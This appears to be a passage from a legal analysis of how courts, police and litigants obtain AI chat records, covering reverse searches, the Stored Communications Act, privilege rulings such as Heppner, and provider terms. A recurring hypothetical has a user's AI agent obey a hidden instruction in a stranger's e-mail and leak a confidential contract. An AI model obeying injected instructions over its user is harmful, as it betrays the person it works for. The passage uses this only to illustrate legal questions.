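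A broader warrant might seek the identity of everyone who asked ChatGPT about a certain subject. Pfefferkorn compares it to a demand for everyone who googled an address where someone later set a fire. The list might include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. The police would have no reason to suspect most of them individually. The list itself would be sensitive for some subjects. EFF, a digital rights group, says people would not want to disclose prompts such as "how to get abortion pills" and "how to protect myself at a protest".

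Such a request risks being a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids because it lets officials search at will and decide for themselves whom to investigate. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant because Google had to search so many accounts.

The reasoning in *Smith* could threaten even the narrow Maine warrant. If OpenAI had to compare the Sherlock Holmes prompt with every user's chats, it searched many innocent people's records to find one suspect. The government could reply that a company also searches its whole customer database when it looks up an e-mail address, and that this isn't considered a general search. The analogy is imperfect because looking up an address doesn't involve searching what other customers wrote. Still, if software compared the chats and OpenAI's staff saw only the match, the other users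 lost very little privacy.

The Colorado Supreme Court considered a reverse keyword search in *People v. Seymour* (2023). Police investigating a house fire that killed five people had asked Google who searched for the house's address in the 15 days before the fire. The court held that people have a privacy interest in their search history under the Colorado Constitution. It added that because searching for information involves free expression, a judge must assess such a warrant with "scrupulous exactitude".

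Suarez and Mieczkowski warn that lawyers in other states can't simply rely on the privacy holding, since it rests on Colorado law. The argument about expression is federal, however, and they think it applies with more force to a prompt than to a few search words. Both precedents may be of limited help to defendants, because both courts admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

The same distinctions would apply to an investigation of the attack on Nora. Suppose detectives have the hidden instruction that made her agent act against her. They could ask her provider which account had used its model to draft that exact text, a request much like the one in Maine. A request for everyone who had asked about prompt injection would cover students, security researchers and possibly Nora, who might have looked the subject up on Thursday.

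Agent logs would allow another kind of reverse search, in which the detectives could ask for every account whose agent had opened the stranger's message. Nearly everyone on that list would be a victim, and the detectives might need the list to warn the victims and measure the damage. They would have good reason to expect evidence in each account, but the provider would have to search its customers' mail activity to find those accounts.

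No federal court had issued a binding decision on reverse searches of chatbot records when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the law in May 2026. OpenAI could refuse broader reverse searches under its policy, which says a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that rule to a prompt that matches many accounts. OpenAI can find one account from a prompt and an answer, which suggests that it could also produce a list of many accounts.

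Such demands can grow quickly. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they came to make up more than a quarter of all warrants it received in the United States.

### Two warrants for known suspects

In *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors already knew whose ChatGPT records they wanted. They had charged Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge Corporation, with misleading investors and misappropriating their money. Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, reports that Kim's lawyers asked the court on 15 June 2026 to block the subpoena to OpenAI. They argued that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would reveal their work on his defence. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI the same day not to respond until she had ruled.

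She then refused to quash the warrant. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she did not decide whether the search would capture privileged defence material, but left Kim free to claim privilege over specific items later. A defendant in his position may therefore have to object after the provider has handed over the records.

Kim could contest the warrant beforehand, but many suspects can't, because a court can issue a gag order that forbids the provider to tell them about it. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would then challenge a warrant on the user's behalf, and whether it has ever fought to have a gag order lifted.

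The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot, Grok, even though xAI's published policy mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn takes this as a further sign that federal investigators get warrants when they want AI users' data. But the xAI warrant is sealed, and two known cases are weak evidence of a general policy.

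### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI services

Investigators in all three cases had warrants, so no judge had to decide whether the SCA required them. The question matters more when a detective has only a subpoena, a litigant wants someone's chats, or a provider wants to disclose them voluntarily. The answer depends on whether an AI service is an electronic communication service, a remote computing service, both or neither.

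Pfefferkorn argues for coverage by comparing a chatbot to a website. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what passes between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even though no person is at the other end. They have disagreed more about which parts are content, but they have accepted search queries and information typed into web forms as content. By that reasoning, prompts and the model's answers are content too. Salgado and Pell argue that a prompt needs no second person to count as content, and they also draw on the Act's legislative history to argue that AI companies are at least remote computing services.

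The website cases show that a message to a website is a communication, but not that the website's owner is an electronic communication service, which must enable its users to communicate. In 2005 a federal court held that the airline JetBlue was not one merely because passengers could book flights through its website. A litigant could argue that a chatbot provider is likewise a party to the conversation and does not carry messages for anyone. Nora's provider has a better claim to be such a service when her agent sends e-mail for her, although her e-mail host delivers it.

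A chatbot provider fits the definition of a remote computing service more easily, since it takes in a user's text, processes it and stores the result.

The rules for the second category, remote computing services, would probably have to protect most chat histories, even if AI providers fit both categories. An electronic communication service must protect only content in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) cites *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), in which a federal court treated Facebook and MySpace as electronic communication services for unopened messages and as remote computing services for opened ones. A chatbot's answer appears on the user's screen at once, so nearly everything in a saved chat resembles an opened message.

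Colorado Lawyer also relies on *Frank v. Gaos*, a suit over Google's practice of passing search queries to other websites. That case settled, so it is weak evidence of what the Act means. The article acknowledges that no reported decision squarely addresses conversations with a chatbot. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, privacy lawyers on a 2026 conference panel thought many chatbots probably fit both definitions but conceded that the Act's "technical and outdated definitions" could lead a court to decide otherwise.

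The Maine affidavit suggests that the federal government thinks the Act applies. The HSI agent cited the Act's sections on compelled disclosure without saying which of its two kinds of service ChatGPT is. Pfefferkorn cautiously treats this as a concession, since the agent may have copied the paragraph from a template for e-mail warrants.

The agent cited the SCA as the source of the Maine court's power to issue the warrant. An ordinary federal warrant is generally valid only within the issuing court's district, but the SCA lets a court with jurisdiction over the crime send a warrant to a company elsewhere in the country. If the SCA does not cover OpenAI, investigators would have more freedom to try legal demands weaker than a warrant, but they might have to apply to a judge in another state when they want a warrant.

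### The order of 3 December 2026

In lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI argued that the SCA covers ChatGPT, as one reason to keep the shooter's chats out of the public court file. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal district court for Northern California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

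Corley found that OpenAI had not given the specific, compelling reasons a party needs to seal court records. Her order is not a general ruling that the Act does not protect chats, and another company, or OpenAI in a later case, could make a fuller argument. Because she is a trial judge, her order does not bind other courts or other judges in her district.

The setting was also unusual because the plaintiffs were suing OpenAI itself, and the dispute was over whether the public could see records in that litigation. Corley did not decide whether an outside litigant could subpoena a provider or whether police need a warrant. She had other grounds for refusing to seal everything, including that the press had already published many of the messages. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim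 as concerning the shooter's accounts, so the order does not settle the position of businesses that use OpenAI's models under separate contracts.

Press accounts of the order report this finding but not the reasoning. Corley may have doubted that a chatbot fits either of the Act's definitions. That reasoning would threaten every chatbot provider's claim to coverage. She may instead have doubted that OpenAI's access to the chats was limited enough for the Act to protect them, in which case each provider's coverage would depend on its terms. Or she may have found only that OpenAI said too little on the point, which would leave the question almost as open as before.

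Even so, litigants can now cite the finding to show that the largest chatbot company tried and failed to prove that the statute applied. Before December, they had to argue around the statute, which most commentators expected to apply.

### When the provider may use the content itself

Section 2702 of the Act protects content held by a remote computing service only if the company holds it "solely" to provide the customer with storage or computer processing, and the customer has not authorised the company to access it "for purposes of providing any services other than storage or computer processing". Section 2703 sets the same conditions when the government demands the content. These conditions do not apply to content in electronic storage with an electronic communication service.

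Answering a prompt shouldn't break the condition, since the model has to process the text to answer. The same goes for Nora's agent reading her calendar to find a free day. An agent memory is a little less clear, because the provider writes the note about the cardiologist itself. But it does so to process her later requests, and the Act expressly protects material that a service creates by processing what a customer sent.

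Training is the most serious difficulty. If Nora has let the provider train on her chats, it may use them to build later models for other customers. The provider could argue that a better model is still a computer processing service, so the purpose is permitted. But the Act refers to services for "such subscriber or customer", and a model sold to everyone is hard to describe as storage or processing for Nora. A court that reads "solely" literally would probably hold that permission to train means the condition is not met.

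That reading would make privacy depend on the user's training setting. A user who had switched training off would have a good claim to protection, while one who had left it on might have none, even for the same conversation. Whether the company had ever trained on a given chat might not matter, because the condition concerns what the provider is authorised to do.

Misuse monitoring is easier to reconcile with the Act's text. A provider that scans for attacks is protecting its processing service, not selling a separate one. E-mail and cloud storage companies similarly scan for spam and malicious software, and if such scanning removed protection, few of them would still have it. The Act's exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property would also be of little use if the provider could never look at the content.

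Copies that a provider keeps for safety after the user deletes a chat are more vulnerable. When Anthropic retains a flagged conversation for up to two years, it is no longer storing the text for the customer's benefit. A litigant could argue that the company now holds the text for its own enforcement work and so doesn't meet the Act's "solely" requirement. If that argument is right, the conversations most relevant to misuse would have the least protection under this part of the Act, and keeping them longer would expose users to outsiders as well as the provider's own staff.

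Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who allege that people at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven. Hiring a contractor does not by itself change the purpose of a review. The argument for misuse monitoring still applies if contractors read chats to check for abuse, but grading answers to improve future models raises the same problem as training.

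OpenAI's defence against a user's privacy suit in another case shows how its interests can conflict. In August 2026, the company argued that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the filing). The broader the permission a provider claims under its terms, the harder it is to argue that it merely stores and processes what users send. A court could also treat the terms as consent to disclosure, which the Act allows even for services it covers.

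### What coverage would change

The table compares the position of an AI provider whose stored chats the Act protects with that of one whose chats it does not.

| Who wants the records | The Act applies | The Act does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Government, for content | Needs a warrant in most cases | Needs a warrant only if the Fourth Amendment requires one |
| Government, for non-content records | Needs a subpoena for basic subscriber data and a court order for most of the rest | Can usually use a subpoena, unless the Fourth Amendment protects the record |
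| Civil litigant, for content | Has to get it from the user | Can subpoena the provider, which may object that the demand is irrelevant or too burdensome |
| Provider, wishing to volunteer content | Needs an exception, such as consent or an emergency | Has to respect its contract, its privacy promises and any other applicable law |

SCA coverage may change little for police seeking the text of chats, since they already tend to get warrants and *Chatrie* gives users a good argument that the Constitution requires them. The SCA also does not provide for courts to exclude evidence that police obtained by violating it, as Perkins Coie points out, so a defendant who wants to keep chats out of a trial generally has to show a Fourth Amendment violation.

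That constitutional argument may be weaker for agents than for chatbots. The panel described by Perkins Coie warned that a court could find no reasonable expectation of privacy when a user relies on layers of agents or outside plug-ins, because so many companies may have access to the data. Nora's agent connected to her e-mail host, her calendar and an airline within a week. If a court ruled that way, the police might need a warrant only because of the statute.

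Civil cases would change more. If the Act applies, the customer's lawyers in the suit over Nora's leaked contract would have to ask her for her chats rather than subpoena her provider directly, as they would like to. Colorado Lawyer cites two federal cases as examples. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, the court ordered the city to authorise the release of text messages held by its pager company, because the city had the right to request them. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid*, the court made a litigant consent to his e-mail provider's release of stored messages.

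This route works well for chats that Nora can download but less well for records she cannot see, such as the reasoning the model generated before it forwarded the contract. That reasoning is probably content, so the provider could not release it on a civil subpoena alone. The Act would let the provider release it with her consent, which she may want to give if the reasoning would prove that a stranger's e-mail caused the leak. The classifier's score is probably a non-content record, which the Act lets the provider give to private parties.

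The attacker would have no such incentive to consent. If they wrote the hidden instruction using an account with the same provider, Nora's employer could not use a civil subpoena to get those chats from the provider. It would have to identify the attacker before seeking the chats from them, even though those chats might be the best evidence of the attacker's identity. The employer could still ask the provider for the name on the account and its sign-in records, since those are not content.

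Coverage could hinder safety work most by restricting voluntary disclosure. A provider that noticed a planned fraud in a user's chats would have to wait for a warrant or find an exception before sending the chats to the police, and the exception for danger of death or serious injury would seldom apply to fraud. Sharing an attacker's prompts with a rival company would also require an exception. The provider could cite its own rights or property if the attacker had targeted its systems, but that argument is weaker when the only victim is another company's customer.

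A provider outside the Act could share all of this much more freely. Without being asked, it could even give the government the chats of a user who had done nothing wrong, and only its own promises and other privacy laws would limit it.

### How often governments ask, and what the companies require

Government demands on OpenAI are still few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they have grown quickly. The company separately counts content requests for material such as prompts and answers, non-content requests for account records, and emergency requests made without legal process.

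| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 in OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, the latest period on its *Trust & transparency* page. Damien Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, had predicted that many more warrants would follow the Maine case, which Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies as *United States v. Hoehner*.

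OpenAI does not always hand over data. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and 146 of the 224 non-content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The content disclosures covered 84 accounts, an average of about 1.4 per successful request. This is consistent with mostly targeted demands, although the average could hide a few broader ones. EFF wants AI companies to publish the number of bulk demands separately, which would show whether there were any.

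OpenAI's rules are stricter for user content than for other records. It discloses content to US law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent", under the policy Pfefferkorn quotes. In the version in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) makes an exception if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. For private lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) promises in a separate notice to produce only what the law permits and to notify users first where possible. The first promise protects users much less if the SCA does not apply, because the law would then permit more disclosure.

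Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on government requests and described its approach in the fourth. It checks each request against the law and challenges or rejects those that are too broad or vague. It tells the affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. EFF credits OpenAI with explicitly acknowledging the warrant requirement but thinks Anthropic could be more precise.

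A company that insists on a warrant can protect users while the law is uncertain, but it can change that policy, and a court can override it. If a judge held that neither the SCA nor the Fourth Amendment required a warrant for chats, OpenAI would have to obey a valid subpoena despite its policy.

### Proposals to amend the Act

In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have strengthened the SCA's protection of content by requiring a warrant for stored messages regardless of age, but the Senate never passed it. A similar rule today would not be enough to protect AI users unless Congress also said which AI services it covered.

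The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 briefing on AI and the Fourth Amendment notes that some federal judges have suggested new privacy legislation for developing technologies, and that Congress could also leave the matter to the courts. It does not recommend a particular amendment. The precedents it cites for going beyond the constitutional minimum are the SCA and the Privacy Protection Act, which limits certain searches that affect free expression.

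The simplest amendment would name AI prompts, answers and memories as protected content. It would also have to address the condition on remote computing services, or a provider's training terms could remove its users' protection. Congress could either remove the condition or state that training and misuse monitoring do not violate it, so that providers could continue both without exposing users' chats to civil subpoenas.

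Pfefferkorn notes that critics have long considered the distinction between the two kinds of service unworkable. Replacing it with one rule for any company that stores users' content would settle the dispute over chatbots and remove the odd difference between opened and unopened messages. It would also limit what AI companies can disclose voluntarily, so Congress would have to decide whether to add an exception that lets them share evidence of attacks with other providers or incident investigators.

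Reverse searches would need separate treatment. The law professor Paul Ohm, whose argument Pfefferkorn summarises, thinks the SCA probably does not authorise them. Congress could confirm that view and ban them, but investigators would then lose this method in cases like the one in Maine, where they used a prompt to identify a user. A narrower rule could allow a search for a prompt and answer distinctive enough to match a single account, but forbid a request for everyone who asked about a subject.

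## United States v. Heppner: what a provider's terms do to confidentiality

A provider's terms of service and privacy policy set out what it may do with users' chats. Courts have begun to treat those documents as evidence of how private the chats were. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court in Manhattan relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy when he ruled that prosecutors could read a defendant's exchanges with Claude. He thought he was the first judge in the country to decide whether such exchanges are privileged.

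Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home under a warrant and took papers and devices that included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Heppner had created these documents after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. He used Claude to write reports on defences he might raise, typed in information from his lawyers, and later shared the results with them. His lawyers had not asked him to do any of this. The prosecutors set the documents aside unread until the judge ruled.

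The agents found the documents in Heppner's home, and he did not contest the warrant, so the government did not have to demand anything from Anthropic. Rakoff therefore had no reason to consider the SCA or the third-party doctrine. He had to decide only whether privilege stopped the government from using documents it already held lawfully.

### Where Heppner's claims failed

Attorney-client privilege protects communications that were between a client and a lawyer, were meant to stay confidential and did, and were made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents lacked at least two of these elements, and perhaps all three.

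The documents failed the first element because Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the claim. In his view, every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Some commentators had argued that it should not matter whether a chatbot is a lawyer because it is more like a word processor, but he answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either.

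He then found that the exchanges were not confidential, mainly because of the privacy policy.

Rakoff found the third element, the purpose of the exchanges, a closer call. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. But because Heppner had acted on his own initiative, Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because it might then have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when a lawyer needs help to understand a client's finances.

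Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had prepared the documents without his lawyers. The documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time, although they influenced it later. Heppner pointed to a federal rule that protects documents a defendant makes while preparing a defence. Rakoff replied that the rule limits what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery and does not apply to papers seized under a warrant. He also declined to follow a 2021 decision from his own court that had protected material a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction.

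### The privacy policy

The February 2025 version of the policy let Anthropic collect users' inputs and Claude's outputs, train Claude on them, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff stressed that Anthropic could disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena. He concluded that Heppner could have had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He also cited a January 2026 order in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which another judge found that ChatGPT users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclose to the company.

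In a footnote, Rakoff extended this reasoning to information Heppner had received from his lawyers. Even if that information was privileged at first, Rakoff wrote, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

Heppner would have lost even without the court's reasoning about the provider's terms, because Claude is not a lawyer. But that reasoning could affect many more people than the rest of the opinion, since other consumer services have similar terms. A critique in Lawfare objects that Rakoff gave the policy's formal terms too much weight. Law firms keep privileged files with cloud companies and do not lose the privilege if they take reasonable steps to protect them. Roth and Wexler's *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* also argues that the test is whether the client took reasonable precautions. The law does not expect clients to study the technical fine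 print of an online service. Roth and Wexler add that training on a chat is unlikely to reveal incriminating details about an identified client to anyone else.

The law firm O'Melveny notes in *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) that some business versions of AI tools, including Claude, come with promises of confidentiality and no training on inputs, which could support an expectation of confidentiality. If Nora asked her personal chatbot about the leaked contract, she might therefore have a weaker claim to confidentiality than a colleague who typed the same question into a company account.

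### Confidentiality is a different test from privacy

The reasonable expectation of confidentiality in privilege law serves a different purpose from the reasonable expectation of privacy in Fourth Amendment law. A privilege keeps relevant evidence out of court, so judges interpret it narrowly, and a client can lose it by sharing the communication with one outsider. The Fourth Amendment usually requires only that the police get a warrant, and it often still protects things that other private parties can see.

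Roth and Wexler give the example of a client who confesses to his lawyer that he robbed a bank and then writes the same thing in his diary. The conversation is privileged, but the diary entry is not. The police still need a warrant to search the client's house for the diary, but once they find it, prosecutors can use the confession.

Most of Nora's records are like the diary. The note about her cardiologist wasn't a communication with a lawyer, so she could not claim attorney-client privilege for it. She could still have a strong claim that the police need a warrant to get it from her provider.

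*Heppner* does not reject that claim, but a prosecutor could try to stretch the ruling. The prosecutor would argue that if a policy makes it unreasonable to expect confidentiality, it also makes it unreasonable to expect privacy. The passage Rakoff quoted from the January order would help the prosecutor because, much like *Miller*, it refers to voluntary disclosure and to records that a company keeps in the normal course of business. But Rakoff wrote four months before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court gave that kind of reasoning much less weight.

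### "Audit, inspect, and monitor"

The prosecutor could find better support in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The Sixth Circuit protected stored e-mail in that case but left open the possibility that a provider's terms could defeat an expectation of privacy. It wrote that a provider's expressed intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its subscribers' e-mails "might be enough" to do so.

The terms in *Warshak* were narrower. The provider, NuVox, had reserved the right to use subscribers' information to operate and protect its service. The court compared this to telephone companies in the 1960s, which could listen to calls when they needed to protect their equipment from illegal use, but callers still had Fourth Amendment rights in what they said. Hotel guests likewise keep their privacy even though maids enter their rooms to change the towels.

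An AI provider's misuse monitoring has a similar purpose but can be far more extensive. Suppose Nora's provider told her plainly that software checks every session, that employees may read any session the software flags, and that the company keeps flagged sessions for two years. That would be useful to know before she connected her mailbox, but it would also come close to announcing an intention to inspect and monitor.

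The more candidly providers describe their safety monitoring, the more they may weaken their users' rights against the state. The loss would affect all users, not only those whose sessions were flagged, because everyone accepts the same terms. A provider could try to protect its users by monitoring less, which would make misuse easier, or by describing its monitoring vaguely, which would leave users unaware of who may read their chats.

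### Why terms may matter less than they seem to

The dilemma is less severe if courts give little weight to terms of service in Fourth Amendment cases, and a later appeals court ruling suggests they might. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit considered files that Google's software had flagged as child sexual abuse material. New York police had opened the files without a warrant, according to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz. Google told users in its terms that it "may" review their content. In a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the court found that this did not extinguish the user's reasonable expectation of privacy against the government. The court adopted the reasoning in *Warshak* but declined to set a general rule about terms of service.

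*Maher* binds the federal courts in New York, including Rakoff's, so a prosecutor there could not use *Heppner* to argue that an ordinary right to review content removes the need for a warrant. The prosecutor could still try to distinguish a company that says it "may" review content from one that says it will. That distinction would be odd, since Google was already scanning the files in *Maher*, and the only difference would be how openly the company had described the scanning.

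Orin Kerr, who supported the government in *Chatrie*, sides with users here. In *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024), he argues that terms should not reduce constitutional rights at all, because a contract between private parties does not settle what the government may do. He compares terms of service to leases and rental agreements, which have little effect on Fourth Amendment rights. He thinks courts that ruled otherwise wrongly borrowed from cases about government employees, where the government owns the workplace and writes the policy.

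The history of the phrase in *Warshak* supports Kerr. The Sixth Circuit traced it to *United States v. Simons* (2000), in which a government employee using the internet at work knew that the government would be watching because it was the employer. An AI provider, by contrast, warns users in its terms only that a company will be watching.

Terms can also help users. In its brief in *Chatrie*, Google (2026) argued that its terms of service and privacy policy protect users, including from unlawful government intrusion. Providers could likewise reduce the dilemma by describing their monitoring in full and adding that staff read chats only for stated safety purposes and that the government must bring a warrant. Under *Warshak*, limited access for a limited purpose is compatible with an expectation of privacy. This wording would help less with a claim of attorney-client privilege, which can fail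 if even one outsider saw the communication.

### Three rulings for people without lawyers

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court, Michigan magistrate judge Anthony Patti reached the opposite result on work product. The defendants in *Warner v. Gilbarco* wanted information about how the plaintiff, who was representing herself, had used AI tools in her case. According to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*, Patti denied the request because they had made it after the deadline and because they were trying to discover the plaintiff's private analysis of the case.

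Patti also rejected the argument that she had waived work product protection by using ChatGPT. A litigant waives that protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti described AI programs as "tools, not persons". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes his warning that the defendants' theory would nullify the protection in "nearly every modern drafting environment". He did not address attorney-client privilege, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out, so his ruling conflicts with Rakoff's only on work product.

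In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), a federal court in Colorado considered the effect of providers' terms more fully. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell accepted that publicly available chatbots collect users' data for training and other purposes, but she did not think this removed all expectation of privacy. Google has access to millions of people's messages, and she asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had therefore given up all confidentiality. She called the Fourth Amendment a "wholly different legal framework" but still drew on *Warshak* and *Carpenter* for the principle that sending information through another company does not forfeit all privacy. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots than for e-mail, because companies design chatbots to invite candid disclosure.

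The plaintiff in *Morgan* still had to name any AI tool he had used with the defendant's confidential documents. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from uploading such documents to an AI service unless its contract forbade training on them, restricted disclosure to third parties and let the user delete them. She acknowledged that this would rule out most free or cheap tools. The plaintiff's own preparation thus stayed protected despite the provider's terms, but those terms were inadequate for the defendant's confidential documents. The two results are consistent because work product stays protected unless an adversary is likely to get it, whereas disclosure to anyone can harm a company's trade secrets.

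The third ruling, *Assini v Hayward*, is the only one of the three in which a litigant demanded chats from the provider. The case is a business dispute in the state trial court for Nassau County, New York. The plaintiffs accuse John Recchio, the former president of a lending company, of breach of contract and unfair competition. Recchio, who represents himself, denies the accusations. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs he had used to prepare court filings and messages in the case, and for any that mentioned them, the company or the claims. On 4 June 2026, Justice Rhonda Fischer found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena.

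Fischer's reasoning is brief. New York protects material prepared solely for litigation, but the plaintiffs had asked for every chat that mentioned the company, and some of those could have been about ordinary business. She did not discuss whether to separate those chats from the protected ones. She also did not mention the SCA, which would probably have blocked the subpoena if it covers OpenAI. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the plaintiffs said they intended to appeal. A higher court may therefore examine these gaps.

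No appeal court is known to have reviewed *Heppner*, *Warner* or *Morgan*, and Roth and Wexler cite all three without noting an appeal.

### Why self-represented litigants do better

The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative". Dominguez Braswell noted that the drafters amended it in 1970 to extend it beyond lawyers' work. A person without a lawyer can therefore claim protection under the rule's plain words.

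Someone who represents themselves also fits Rakoff's account of the doctrine better than Heppner did. If the doctrine's purpose is to protect an advocate's thinking, a person acting as their own advocate needs that protection as much as a lawyer does. Heppner had lawyers and worked apart from them. Dominguez Braswell distinguished Heppner's case on this ground and because it was criminal.

Treating consumer terms as a waiver of protection would also be unfair. A large firm can pay for AI tools with strict confidentiality terms, while someone without a lawyer may have only a consumer chatbot, and so would have to reveal more about how they prepared.

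Other rulings suggest that a party with a lawyer can still have its AI chats protected in a civil case. In *Tate Group v. Legacy*, a Texas judge read the ChatGPT conversations of a company's representative in private and protected most of them. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he expressly disagreed with *Heppner*. *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company still had to identify the documents it had received in discovery and shared with ChatGPT. In *Tym v. Cerno*, the court followed *Morgan* but only "at this time and for this case", as Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* notes.

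Roth and Wexler think Rakoff misread the doctrine, because the federal rules for both civil and criminal cases expressly cover documents that parties make themselves. They concede that the protection is limited. In a civil case, an opponent can overcome it by showing that they have a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get its equivalent elsewhere.

The doctrine would protect little of what Nora's provider holds. If she asked her agent on Friday how to defend herself against a threatened lawsuit over the leak, that chat might be protected. Her instructions from Monday and the agent's log of the leak would not be, because nobody made them for litigation.

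### Proposals for an AI privilege

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a discussion of a much broader protection, an "AI privilege", and wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Such a privilege could protect Nora's questions about her heart even if they had nothing to do with a lawsuit.

The proposal has not become law. The law professor Ira Robbins wrote in November 2025 that no statute defined such a privilege. *AI Privilege*, an August 2026 overview from the International Center for Law & Economics, discusses what lawmakers would have to decide but mentions no bill to create one.

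Rakoff took his point about human relationships from Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege*, which argues that chatbots lack what justifies the existing privileges. A lawyer or therapist has an enforceable duty of secrecy and can lose their licence for breaking it, whereas a provider can change its terms. The Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) after nearly every state had done so and clinicians had agreed that treatment depends on confidentiality. Robbins finds no comparable evidence for chatbots, and observes that people already confide in services that have no privilege. He also warns that people could pass damaging material through a chatbot to hide it from a court, and that companies could use the privilege to keep regulators from seeing how their systems behave.

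He accepts that some people turn to chatbots because they cannot afford a therapist or feel ashamed to see one. For them he proposes confidentiality laws that would limit how long providers keep sensitive chats and how they use them, backed by audits and penalties. Judges could still order disclosure when a case required it.

Roth and Wexler would rather apply existing privileges. Courts have long protected a client's exchanges with an interpreter or accountant if the client needed that person's help to get legal advice, even if the client rather than the lawyer chose the helper. Roth and Wexler argue that a chatbot could qualify too, for instance when the client of an overworked public defender uses one to organise the facts before a meeting. They admit that Heppner might have failed this test as well. Their approach would avoid creating a sweeping new privilege, but no privilege would cover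 Nora's medical questions.

### Exceptions for danger

A privilege would keep chats out of evidence, but it would not by itself stop a provider from scanning them. The International Center for Law & Economics says it is difficult to justify hiding chats from courts while the company can examine them for training, advertising or other business purposes. It suggests that a credible privilege might require providers to be technically unable, or legally forbidden, to read protected conversations. Either requirement would end misuse monitoring of those conversations. To preserve that monitoring, a statute would have to distinguish safety review from commercial use and provide that safety review does not waive the privilege. Otherwise, a court that followed *Heppner* could find that the monitoring had destroyed confidentiality.

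The statute would also have to let providers act on what they find. Attorney-client privilege does not cover exchanges that further a crime or fraud, and Roth and Wexler expect that exception to apply to chatbots. The exception should apply to the chats of an attacker who used a chatbot to write the instruction that Nora's agent obeyed. But judges apply it after hearing evidence, while a provider's staff may have only a classifier's score and a few messages when they decide whether to warn someone. The statute would have to protect staff who made a reasonable mistake, or they might wait too long to give a warning.

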